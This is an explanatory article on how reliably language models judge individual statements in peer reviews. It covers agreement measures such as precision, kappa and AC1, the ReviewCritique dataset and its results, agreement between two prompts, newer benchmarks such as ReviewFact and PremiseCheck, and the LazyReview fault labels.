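# Reliability of language models as judges of review statements

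## Judging a review comment, and how the judge is scored

In peer review, scientists check one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process at artificial intelligence conferences. Authors submit a manuscript without their names on it. Three to five reviewers, who are also researchers, read it independently, and each writes a report evaluating the work, usually with numerical scores. The authors see the reports and may answer them in an author response, or rebuttal. A meta-reviewer, or area chair, then reads the reports, the response and any discussion among the reviewers, and writes a summary and their own evaluation. A meta-reviewer typically handles 10 to 20 manuscripts. Senior organisers make the final decision.

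Meta-reviewers have to decide which statements in each review to believe. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, and its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* warn that criticisms often rest on misunderstandings or on details the reviewer missed. The guidelines also ask area chairs to look out for blanket statements, such as "not novel" without a supporting reference. ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of the reviews and not just the average score.

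Language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, are an obvious candidate for this work, but conferences differ on how much they allow software to do. ICML bars area chairs from using generative AI in any form for their own work. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that checks whether review comments are specific, verifiable and useful to the authors.

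### Writing reviews, finding flaws, judging statements

A language model that judges review statements reads a review somebody else wrote and decides whether a particular statement in it is sound. Its reliability as a judge means its reliability at this task alone, which is easy to confuse with two other ways a model can take part in peer review. One is writing a review. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with reviews by three models. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for a talk. The other is looking for flaws in a draft without writing a full review. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) studies that task, with the aim of giving authors a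 short list of separate concerns before they submit.

A model's success at finding flaws in papers is weak evidence that it can judge review statements, because human reviews serve as the answer key in the first task and as the material being judged in the second. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, that includes both tasks. Its flaw-finding test uses 993 papers and scores a model's list of weaknesses by its resemblance to the lists human reviewers wrote. Its judging test reuses 11,376 sentences from human reviews, each with an expert's label. A model that repeats a reviewer's mistaken objection therefore earns credit in the flaw-finding test, although accepting the same objection in the judging test would be an error.

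Judging a criticism also requires access to the paper being criticized. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), models began to process full manuscripts around 2023. Earlier systems mostly handled narrower tasks, such as predicting acceptance from an abstract.

### What makes a statement deficient

Suppose a paper presents a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The authors trained the program five times from different random starting points, and they report how much the results varied. Three reviewers each write a sentence:

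- "The authors trained the program only once, so the improvement may be luck."
- "The paper overlooks important earlier work."
- "Chest X-rays are a tired subject and I did not enjoy reading about them again."

The sentence about training is false, and anyone with the paper can show it. The complaint about earlier work may well be true, but the reviewer doesn't name any, so the authors and meta-reviewer can't check the complaint or act on it. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole reviews: a review can be technically correct but under-justified. The remark about X-rays is a matter of taste, so nothing in the paper could make it true or false.

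Datasets differ on how many of these sentences are at fault. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, would call all three "deficient". Their definition covers factual errors, misreadings of the paper, a lack of constructive feedback, criticisms without supporting evidence, and overly subjective, emotional or offensive judgements. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, look for "misinformed" statements, which they define as criticisms that are incorrect or contain an incorrect premise, and questions that the paper already answers. Only the sentence about training fits this definition. A judge that flags only that sentence would catch one of the three faults under Du and colleagues' definition, but would make no mistakes under Ryu and colleagues'.

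Even a definition limited to falsehood needs a rule for statements that are only partly true. The scoring rubric in *PaperCritic* (2026), a work on training AI reviewers, fails a review point that contains even one material false premise, even if the rest is valid. A polite question such as "The idea is promising, but could the authors train the program more than once?" would also fail if the program had already been trained several times, because the question presupposes a single run.

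The unit of judgement also matters. Du and colleagues label single sentences, while Ryu and colleagues label review points, which are self-contained criticisms or questions of any length. Splitting a review into sentences is mechanical and easy to repeat, but it produces sentences such as "This undermines the main claim", which nobody can assess without the sentence before. Review points avoid this problem, but a person or a model must first decide where one criticism ends and the next begins.

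### A language model as judge

The basic set-up requires no special training of the model. A researcher writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language that states the criteria, and supplies the paper and the review. Du and colleagues number the sentences of the review so that the model can attach an answer to each, and they add the authors' response, which a human meta-reviewer would also have. They leave out figures and tables, so the model cannot directly check a complaint about a missing curve in a graph.

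A prompt also has to separate the quality of the review from the quality of the paper, since a harsh review of a bad paper can be sound. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) explicitly tells the model to rate the review, not the paper.

A judge may return a label, a score, an explanation or a mixture of these. Du and colleagues' judge returns a yes or no for each sentence, with a reason whenever it finds a fault. Ryu and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 and turn the score into a label by counting 1 and 2 as "misinformed". In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, the model rates the whole review for understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and adds a written rationale and a confidence level.

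Rating a review on many dimensions can provide less information than the number of scores suggests. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 3,563 reviews on nine dimensions, and the ratings largely collapsed into a single factor. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* notes that model judges are also sensitive to an item's position in the prompt and biased towards text from models of the same family. The second bias is a problem when a model may have written the review.

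Researchers measure how often a judge is right by comparing its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. Experts in the field usually produce these by reading the paper and its reviews and labeling each statement by hand. Author responses may take less work to collect, and authors are quick to point out a reviewer's errors, but Du and colleagues decided against relying on them alone. Authors can be wrong or overstate their contribution, they sometimes give in to a mistaken reviewer to avoid conflict, and they mostly respond only to the listed weaknesses. Experts also disagree with each other. When a model's label differs from the reference label, the model is probably wrong more often than the expert, but not always.

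### Measures of agreement

Once each statement has a reference label and a label from the judge, it falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are deficient statements that the judge flags, and false positives (FP) are sound statements that it flags. False negatives (FN) are deficient statements that it misses, and true negatives (TN) are sound statements that it leaves alone. The four common measures follow directly:

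$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are deficient. Recall is the share of deficient statements that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low. Accuracy is the share of all statements on which the judge and the reference label agree.

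Two judges who label at random will still agree some of the time, and chance-corrected measures subtract that agreement. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, which equals accuracy when one of the two "judges" is the reference label, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of statements that each of them flags. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

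Gwet's AC1 has the same form with a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o-p_\gamma}{1-p_\gamma}, \qquad p_\gamma = 2q(1-q), \quad q=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

Both coefficients equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than their own estimate of chance. These estimates diverge when one label is rare. If nearly every statement is sound, $p_e$ approaches 1, because two judges who almost never flag anything will almost always agree. The AC1 term $p_\gamma$ instead approaches 0, and it never exceeds 0.5.

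### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 review sentences, 63 are deficient, close to the 6.27% that Du and colleagues found in human reviews. A judge flags 180 sentences, 30 of them correctly, which gives 30 true positives, 150 false positives, 33 false negatives and 787 true negatives. The table compares this judge with two that do not read the sentences.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | AC1 |
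|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 180, 30 correctly | 81.7% | 16.7% | 47.6% | 24.7% | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Flags nothing | 93.7% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.93 |
| Flags everything | 6.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 11.9% | 0 | −0.87 |

Accuracy is misleading whenever deficient statements are rare. Here 937 sentences are sound and only 63 are deficient, so each flag risks lowering accuracy, and the most accurate judge is the one that flags nothing and finds no deficient sentence. Precision and recall are more useful for assessing the judge that flags 180 sentences. It finds 30 of the deficient sentences, nearly half, but five of every six flags are wrong. It still does better than chance, since 180 flags placed at random would find about 11.

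AC1, like accuracy, gives a high score here (0.93) to a judge that flags nothing, which is surprising given its reputation as the remedy for rare labels. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, recommends AC1 based on psychiatric diagnoses. In one of its cases, two raters interviewed eight patients, agreed that seven did not have avoidant personality disorder, and disagreed about the eighth. Raw agreement was 88%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.858. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers AC1 for the same reason when comparing human and model judgements of search results. The two clinicians never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so their figures contain no evidence that they can recognise it together, even if a kappa of 0 seems harsh for one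 disagreement. A judge whose job is to find rare faults should likewise score 0 if it flags nothing, as it does under kappa.

Verbal grades make this problem worse. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, values up to 0.20 are "slight" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Landis and Koch conceded that the boundaries were arbitrary. On that scale, the same labels from the judge that flags 180 sentences show slight agreement by kappa and substantial agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 and against comparing AC1 values with kappa values.

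*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends dropping both. It argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and favours balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the deficient statements and recall on the sound ones. Balanced accuracy is 65.8% for the judge that flags 180 and 50% for each of the others, which is a sensible ranking. The premise that the true labels are known holds only partly for review statements, because their labels are expert opinions.

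Collot and colleagues also have a different purpose from a meta-reviewer, since they want to compare how often different models misbehave. In their example, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and judge B catches 47 with 69 false alarms. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, but B scores higher on accuracy and F1. Someone who will recheck every flag by hand might well choose A, but a conference that sends each flag straight to the reviewer as a complaint has good reason to choose B.

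F1 is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are deficient. A judge that flags everything scores 11.9% in the worked example. In a different part of the benchmark by Lou and colleagues, models had to pick out correct equations, and a quarter of the equations were correct. Marking every equation correct scored 40% there, and nearly all the openly available models did worse. A higher base rate also raises the F1 of a competent judge. If the judge that flags 180 sentences kept its recall of 47.6% and still flagged 16% of sound sentences, but half of all sentences were deficient, its precision would rise from 16.7% to 75% and its F1 from 24.7% to 58%, even though it would be no better at telling deficient sentences from sound ones.

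## ReviewCritique: labelling each sentence of a review as deficient or reliable

ReviewCritique is a collection of 380 human-written peer reviews in which experts marked every sentence as deficient or reliable. Du and colleagues presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. They used it to test whether language models could spot the deficient statements in reviews, which is one part of a meta-reviewer's job. The models they tested are now more than two years old, so the scores are out of date. Researchers still use the labels, and were testing newer models against some of them in October 2026.

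### Building the labels

The reviews concern 100 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The papers were submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023, and their reviews are public on OpenReview. Du and colleagues chose 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, all from one field so that they could recruit enough qualified annotators. For each paper, they retrieved the version the reviewers read, the last one uploaded before the deadline. A later version might include an experiment that a reviewer had rightly said was missing.

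Forty NLP researchers did the labelling. All had several first-author papers at leading conferences; 16 held doctorates and 15 had served as area chairs. They picked papers close to their expertise and handled one a week, so the work took six months. Each annotator first read the submission, all its reviews, the meta-review and the authors' response. They then went through the reviews sentence by sentence and briefly explained each label of deficient.

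The experts who labelled the sentences applied a definition of "deficient" with four criteria, one of which, a lack of constructive feedback, is very broad. Taken literally, it covers a sentence that merely states what the paper is about. The experts evidently read it more narrowly, since they flagged only about one sentence in sixteen, but the written criteria don't specify how narrowly.

The annotators read the authors' response, but Du and colleagues did not treat it as ground truth, because authors may make errors or concessions and may add information that was absent from the submission. For example, a reviewer who asked for a missing experiment was right at the time, even if the authors have since run it.

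Two annotators independently labelled the reviews of each paper. Where they disagreed, a senior expert with experience as an area chair removed or rewrote the unconvincing annotations. Of the 11,376 sentences, 713 (6.27%) were labelled deficient, and 272 of the 380 reviews (72%) contain at least one. The share of deficient sentences is higher in reviews of rejected papers (7.40%) than in reviews of accepted papers (5.26%).

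Du and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed. If both overlooked the fault in a sentence, that sentence would never have reached the senior expert. *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) gives some idea of how firm the labels are. The researchers divided the reviews of four of the papers into 185 larger units and relabelled them. One researcher labelled the units and a second checked them, and they agreed on 86% before discussing the rest. They differed mainly over whether a minor problem was serious enough to count. The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how many units each of them flagged, because two people who each flagged 7% at random would agree 87% of the time.

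Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, examined 50 factual errors from ReviewCritique that their own checking software had missed. Their annotators found the expert label questionable in 20 of the 50. These were hard cases, so the proportion among all the labels is probably much lower. Still, some of the labels are plainly debatable. For example, an expert marked a reviewer's statement that a paper's motivation was unclear as an error because the paper does state a motivation, but a stated motivation can still be unclear.

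### Reviews written by language models

Du and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 each review 20 of the papers, for a total of 60 reviews. The prompt contained ICLR's guidelines for reviewers, two human reviews as examples and a template to fill in. A separate group of annotators labelled these reviews without being told that language models had written them.

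Du and colleagues found that 225 of the 1,611 sentences in the model-written reviews were deficient (13.97%), more than twice the rate in human reviews. All 60 model-written reviews contained at least one. The models' rate was higher for accepted papers (17.73%) than for rejected ones (10.14%), the reverse of the human pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that people who want to reject a paper list many weaknesses and overstate some of them, whereas the models made the same generic criticisms of every paper, and such criticisms are more often wrong when the paper is good. The models' scores support this, averaging 7.43 out of 10 for accepted papers and 7.47 for rejected ones, compared with 6.41 and 4.81 from human reviewers. Some of the gap between the human and model rates of deficient sentences could come from the comparison itself, since different annotators labelled the two groups of reviews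 and only 20 of the 100 papers had model-written ones.

The annotators also sorted the deficient sentences into 23 types of error. "Misunderstanding" means that the reviewer misread the paper, and "neglect" means that the reviewer overlooked something the paper states. An "inexpert statement" comes from a lack of knowledge of the field. An "out-of-scope" comment asks for work beyond what the paper set out to do. The table gives the leading types as shares of all deficient sentences and as rates per 1,000 review sentences, with the rates calculated from the published shares and totals.

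| Error type | Share of human faults | Share of model faults | Per 1,000 human sentences | Per 1,000 model sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 22.86% | 9.87% | 14 | 14 |
| Neglect | 19.64% | 5.83% | 12 | 8 |
| Inexpert statement | 18.23% | 6.73% | 11 | 9 |
| Out-of-scope | 4.35% | 30.49% | 3 | 42 |
| Superficial review | 2.66% | 9.42% | 2 | 13 |

A sentence by a model was about as likely to contain a misunderstanding as a sentence by a person, and only slightly less likely to be inexpert. The models' shares for these two faults are lower because the models committed so many other faults, above all requests for experiments outside the paper's scope. The rates therefore do not support the impression from the shares that models rarely misunderstand papers, or Du and colleagues' conclusion that models make far fewer inexpert statements than people do. Each of the first three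 rows is based on only 13 to 22 sentences by models, so small differences between the rates mean little.

### Two prompts and two ways of combining them

The test of models as judges used only the human-written reviews. Because a model's answers can depend on how a question is worded, Du and colleagues wrote two prompts. Both give the model the role of meta-reviewer for an NLP conference, list the four criteria, and supply the paper's title and text, the numbered sentences of one review and the authors' response. With the first prompt, Labeling-All, the model labels every sentence "Yes" if it is reliable or "No" if it is deficient, and gives a reason for each "No". With the second, Select-Deficient, it lists only the sentences it considers deficient, with reasons.

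They then combined the two sets of answers in two ways. Under Both "No", a sentence counts as flagged only if the model flagged it under both prompts, which should raise precision and lower recall. Under Either "No", one flag is enough, which should have the opposite effect.

The models were given less information than the annotators. Their prompts left out the paper's figures and tables, its other reviews and the meta-review. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models could not process a whole paper at the time, so they received a shortened one. The Gemini model was the lighter "Flash" version.

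The table gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages. Du and colleagues calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged the scores, so an F1 value here is not the harmonic mean of the corresponding precision and recall.

| Measure | Setting | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Labeling-All | 14.91 | 16.86 | 16.58 | 13.63 |
| Precision | Select-Deficient | 17.18 | 17.69 | 14.71 | 13.95 |
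| Precision | Both "No" | 18.71 | 17.14 | 17.01 | 16.16 |
| Precision | Either "No" | 14.72 | 16.94 | 14.46 | 12.46 |
| Recall | Labeling-All | 34.49 | 34.26 | 34.13 | 42.49 |
| Recall | Select-Deficient | 34.59 | 26.61 | 43.60 | 31.16 |
| Recall | Both "No" | 21.40 | 18.70 | 27.05 | 23.51 |
| Recall | Either "No" | 47.68 | 42.12 | 50.37 | 50.02 |
| F1 | Labeling-All | 18.38 | 20.35 | 19.76 | 18.19 |
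| F1 | Select-Deficient | 20.30 | 18.71 | 19.72 | 17.46 |
| F1 | Both "No" | 16.85 | 15.78 | 18.28 | 16.67 |
| F1 | Either "No" | 20.66 | 21.99 | 20.34 | 18.43 |

Claude 3 Opus had the best F1, 21.99, under Either "No". That is a little less than twice the score of about 11.8 that a judge would get by flagging every sentence. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model tested, scored 12.22 under Labeling-All, hardly better than flagging every sentence.

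The average paper in the set has about 114 review sentences, of which seven are deficient. At its best setting, Claude 3 Opus would flag about 18 of them and catch three of the seven deficient ones. A meta-reviewer who picked 18 sentences at random would find one. The flags were therefore better than chance, but five out of six were wrong.

All the models had higher recall than precision in every setting, so they flagged more sentences than the experts did. The broad wording of the criteria may partly explain this. The prompts gave two examples of deficient sentences and none of a dull but acceptable one.

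### Agreement between the two prompts

If a model flags a sentence under two different prompts, the second flag could serve as a second opinion. It is less useful the more often the model makes the same mistakes under both prompts.

Suppose that GPT-4's errors under the two prompts were independent. Among sound sentences, those flagged under one prompt would then be no likelier than the others to be flagged under the other, and the same would hold among deficient sentences. The precision of Both "No" would follow from the odds. Before any flag, the odds that a sentence is deficient are 0.0627 to 0.9373, or 0.067. A flag under Labeling-All is right 14.91% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 0.175, or 2.62 times the starting odds. A flag under Select-Deficient is right 17.18% of the time, which multiplies the starting odds by 3.10. Independent pieces of evidence multiply:

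$$0.067 \times 2.62 \times 3.10 \approx 0.54, \qquad \frac{0.54}{1+0.54} \approx 35\%$$

The actual precision was 18.71%, hardly above the 17.18% that Select-Deficient reached alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus gained even less from the second prompt. If the errors had been independent, the two models would have reached about 34% and 40%, but they reached only 17.01% and 17.14%. For Claude 3 Opus, this was slightly below its precision with Select-Deficient alone.

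The published scores imply that in 1,000 review sentences, GPT-4 would flag about 123 sound ones as deficient under Labeling-All and about 105 under Select-Deficient. If the two sets of errors were independent, GPT-4 would flag only about 14 sound sentences under both. The scores imply about 58, which is more than half of the sound sentences it flagged under Select-Deficient.

This calculation is approximate because it treats averages over papers as if they came from a single pool of sentences. The scores for Either "No" provide a check, since the number of sentences flagged under at least one prompt must equal the two separate totals minus the overlap. This gives about 170 wrong flags per 1,000 sentences, and the published precision of Either "No" implies about 173. The averaging therefore seems to introduce little error, and certainly too little to explain the gap between 35% and 19%.

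The shared errors have at least two possible explanations, which cannot be distinguished from the scores. The same model read the same paper and criteria both times, so it may have repeated a misreading or applied the same overly strict idea of "constructive feedback". The reference labels could also be wrong. If both experts overlooked a real flaw and the model noticed it twice, both flags count as errors.

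Either way, a second prompt to the same model is a poor substitute for a second judge. This also matters for building datasets, because Wu and colleagues observe that collections with detailed labels on review statements are often too small to train models on, and suggest having language models produce more labels. Keeping only the flags that two prompts agree on would remove about half of GPT-4's wrong flags, but also more than a third of its correct ones, and four out of five remaining flags would still be wrong.

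### The faults that models missed

Du and colleagues also counted how many sentences of each error type the three commercial models found. The last six rows of this table show the types they single out as especially hard to detect. The first four rows show the most common types, for comparison.

| Error type | Deficient sentences | Found by GPT-4 | Found by Claude 3 Opus | Found by Gemini 1.5 Flash |
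|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 163 | 77 | 111 | 120 |
| Neglect | 140 | 75 | 100 | 122 |
| Inexpert statement | 130 | 68 | 80 | 100 |
| Vague critique | 66 | 39 | 52 | 57 |
| Inaccurate summary | 41 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Writing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Superficial review | 19 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Experiment | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradiction | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unstated statement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

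The six hard types contain 100 sentences in total. GPT-4 found 14 of them, Claude 3 Opus 10 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 15. Of the other 613 sentences, they found 53%, 69% and 80%, respectively.

At least 74 of those 100 sentences summarize or praise the paper rather than criticize it. The summaries are inaccurate, and the praise, which Du and colleagues filed under "writing" and "experiment", is for prose or experiments that the annotator thought needed improvement. The models were fairly good at identifying unfair complaints but very poor at identifying undeserved praise.

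Du and colleagues connect this with how the models behave as reviewers. When the models wrote reviews, they praised the writing of every paper, including the 15% that the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer agreed were hard to follow. A model that rates every paper as well written has no basis for labelling the same praise from a reviewer as deficient.

The design of the test offers two other explanations. One is the wording of the criteria, which mention weaknesses without evidence but not strengths without evidence. This would not explain the results for inaccurate summaries, which are factual errors and so fall under the criteria. The other is that the model was given the authors' response. Authors point out when a reviewer has misunderstood or overlooked something in the paper, so the model could often identify those types of error from the response. But authors don't dispute praise,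 and they seldom correct a summary. Du and colleagues did not report a run without the response, so readers can't tell how many of the model's successes came from reading the paper and how many from relying on the response.

The counts also fit poorly with the main results. Added up over all types, they give a recall of 47% for GPT-4, 61% for Claude 3 Opus and 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The corresponding averages under Either "No" are 47.68%, 42.12% and 50.37%. Averaging by paper could cause such a gap if a model did best on the papers with the most deficient sentences, but it would be odd for this to affect two models so strongly and the third not at all. The contrast between easy and hard types is large enough to hold despite the discrepancy, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

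### Scores for the explanations

A meta-reviewer needs to know why a sentence was flagged. For each deficient sentence that a model correctly flagged, Du and colleagues compared the model's explanation with the expert's using two automatic measures. ROUGE measures word overlap, where ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to represent words as lists of numbers and compares those, so different words with similar meanings can also match. The results below are for Select-Deficient, on a scale from 0 to 100.

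| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.13 | 2.71 | 14.64 | 55.63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.18 | 3.69 | 17.52 | 57.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.47 | 2.98 | 16.38 | 56.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.94 | 1.95 | 13.78 | 57.09 |

Du and colleagues call these scores low and conclude that the models struggled to articulate their reasoning, but the scores are too weak a basis for that conclusion. For example, an expert might explain what is wrong with the false claim that the X-ray paper's authors trained their program only once by writing "The authors trained the program five times and report the spread." A model that answered "Section 4 gives standard deviations over repeated runs" would make the same point but get a ROUGE-1 of 0, because it shares no words with the expert's explanation. The answer "The authors trained the program one time and omit the spread"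 would score 73 despite getting the facts backwards.

BERTScore handles the first of these cases better, because it can match a paraphrase to the original. But it can still give a high score to a sentence that differs from the expert's only in the word that matters. It also barely separated the six models tested, which all scored between 55.23 and 57.28. Llama 3 70B came second on BERTScore but last on ROUGE-1.

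Two experts annotated each paper, but Du and colleagues do not report how closely their explanations match. If experts who agree about a fault typically share a fifth of their words, a score of 20.18 is as good as a person's. The experts' explanations average only about 21 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that wrote longer ones would score lower for that alone. Each model was scored only on the sentences it had flagged correctly, and these differ from model to model.

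The overlap scores show only that the models did not reproduce the experts' wording, and that Claude 3 Opus came somewhat closer than the others. Someone has to check an explanation against the paper to find out whether it is correct. Even a correct explanation might not be the reason the model flagged the sentence.

### Later uses and newer models

In 2025, Lou and colleagues reused the dataset for one of the four tasks in AAAR-1.0, a benchmark presented at ICML. Their team overlaps with the ReviewCritique team, and for this task AAAR-1.0 reprints the 2024 results, with credit. Lou and colleagues ran newer models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, only on the other tasks, so the figures for this task do not show how 2025 models perform. Lou and colleagues also warn that language models may have trained on material from OpenReview, which could inflate any score on this data.

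A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no test of a 2025 or 2026 model on the original task with all 713 deficient sentences. Two works come close. Khatri and Patwardhan tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on their 185 relabelled units and report a precision of 0.54, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.53. This F1 is probably not a great improvement on 21.99. For a related task, naming the type of error, they report a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can be lower than both only if the scores are averages over several categories. If they averaged the first scores over "deficient" and "not deficient" in the same way, the recall of 0.53 is close to the 0.50 that guessing would achieve.

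In October 2026, Song and colleagues tested much newer models on a narrower question. Their benchmark, ReviewFact, draws on ReviewCritique but counts as errors only the deficient sentences that misstate the paper (the types misunderstanding, neglect, unstated statement and inaccurate summary). It leaves out all other deficient sentences, very short sentences, and sentences that only summarise the paper or list its strengths. Of the remaining 6,466 comments, 308 (4.8%) are errors. The models saw the paper but not the authors' response, and returned a probability that each comment was correct.

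Song and colleagues report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen wrong comment a lower probability of being correct than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect sorting scores 100. AUROC cannot be converted into the F1 scores of 2024, and the statements and inputs also differ, so comparing the two sets of results does not show how much models have improved.

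The labels remained hard to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 when it judged one comment at a time and reasoned in writing before answering. Without the reasoning it scored 49.3, no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.0, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that did not reason first, scored 47.4. GPT-5.5 did better on neglect (67.8) than on misunderstanding (59.5), as did the models of 2024. Many of the sampled misses had questionable labels, so some of the apparent failures must be due to the labels.

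Judging all the comments of a review together, as Du and colleagues had done, raised the score of GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 49.3 to 67.8. This cost less than a tenth as much as using GPT-5.5 with reasoning to judge the comments one at a time.

In Song and colleagues' own system, PremiseCheck, a language model rewrites each comment as a few explicit claims without seeing the paper. A second, much cheaper model then estimates whether each claim holds in the paper, and the comment receives the score of its lowest-scoring claim. PremiseCheck reached 69.0 on whole reviews. Averaging its rankings with those of GPT-5.5 gave 71.5, the best result. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so averaging corrected some of each method's mistakes. In 2024, combining two prompts to one model had corrected very few mistakes in this way.

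Comment length also predicts the labels. Longer comments are more often wrong, perhaps because they make more claims. Song and colleagues report that combining PremiseCheck with word count scored 70.2, which was 3.3 points better than word count alone. Word count alone must therefore score about 67, more than GPT-5.5 scored when it read the paper and judged comments one at a time. GPT-5.5 did detect something besides length, since it still scored between 61 and 67 among comments of similar length. Du and colleagues did not compare their models with word count, so it is unknown how much of the 2024 performance word count could have matched.

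The comments ranked most suspicious matter most to a meta-reviewer with limited time. Song and colleagues examined the top 5% from each system. GPT-5.5's selection contained hardly more errors than a random one, while PremiseCheck's contained two to three times as many, or roughly one error in every seven to ten flagged comments. They also simulated an area chair who reads only the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Among papers with at least one factual error in their reviews, the area chair would find an error in 40% of cases using PremiseCheck on whole reviews and in 29% using GPT-5.5.

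## LazyReview, ReviewGuard and TADDLE: detecting named faults in reviews

Du and colleagues asked their judges whether a statement was deficient in any of several loosely defined ways. The alternative is to give the judge a list of specific faults and ask which, if any, are present. Conferences already use such lists. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has let authors report common problems with their reviews, such as rudeness, and area chairs decide whether each report has merit. A named fault has a definition, which should help judges agree, and the reviewer can see what to fix.

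### LazyReview: faults from the reviewing guidelines

NLP researchers call it "lazy thinking" when a reviewer dismisses a paper by a rule of thumb instead of analysing it. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines have listed types of lazy thinking since 2021. At ACL 2023, these types accounted for 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews. For example, one reviewer called an approach "still useful but not very novel". Under the guidelines, reviewers should support such a broad claim with references. Another reviewer doubted a method because its authors had tested it only on German.

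Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW*, turned the guidelines into a labelled dataset. They had GPT-4 search the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews from 2022 for segments that might contain lazy thinking, and it picked out 1,776, each one to five sentences long. Annotators confirmed about three quarters of a sample of 100. The paper also reports a recall of 1.00 for GPT-4, but this figure is meaningless because the sample came from the segments GPT-4 had picked and couldn't include any it had missed.

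Two PhD students labelled 500 of the segments, and a postdoctoral researcher resolved their disagreements. The annotators chose among 16 types of lazy thinking, "none" and "not enough information". The most common type was a request for extra experiments without a good reason. The annotators saw the whole review but not the paper, so their labels describe how the reviewer argued, not whether the reviewer was right. A comment labelled lazy for dismissing a paper as "not very novel" may well be correct.

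The students first tried out the instructions in three rounds of 50 segments. With the original guidelines, Cohen's kappa was 0.31. They mostly agreed on which segments were unproblematic, but not on which fault the others had. Fuller descriptions of the faults raised kappa to 0.38 on the same segments, and adding a labelled example of each fault raised it to 0.52 on new ones. A second group of students reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. With so few segments, the first increase could be due to chance, and the segments in the last round may have been easier. Still, kappa rose overall in both groups.

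### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

Purkayastha and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models, which are now several generations old. Each model had to decide whether a segment was lazy thinking and, as a separate task, name the type. The researchers tested the models with zero-shot prompts, which contain only instructions, and with few-shot prompts, which also contain solved examples (here only one, since more did not help). They also tested them after fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled segments.

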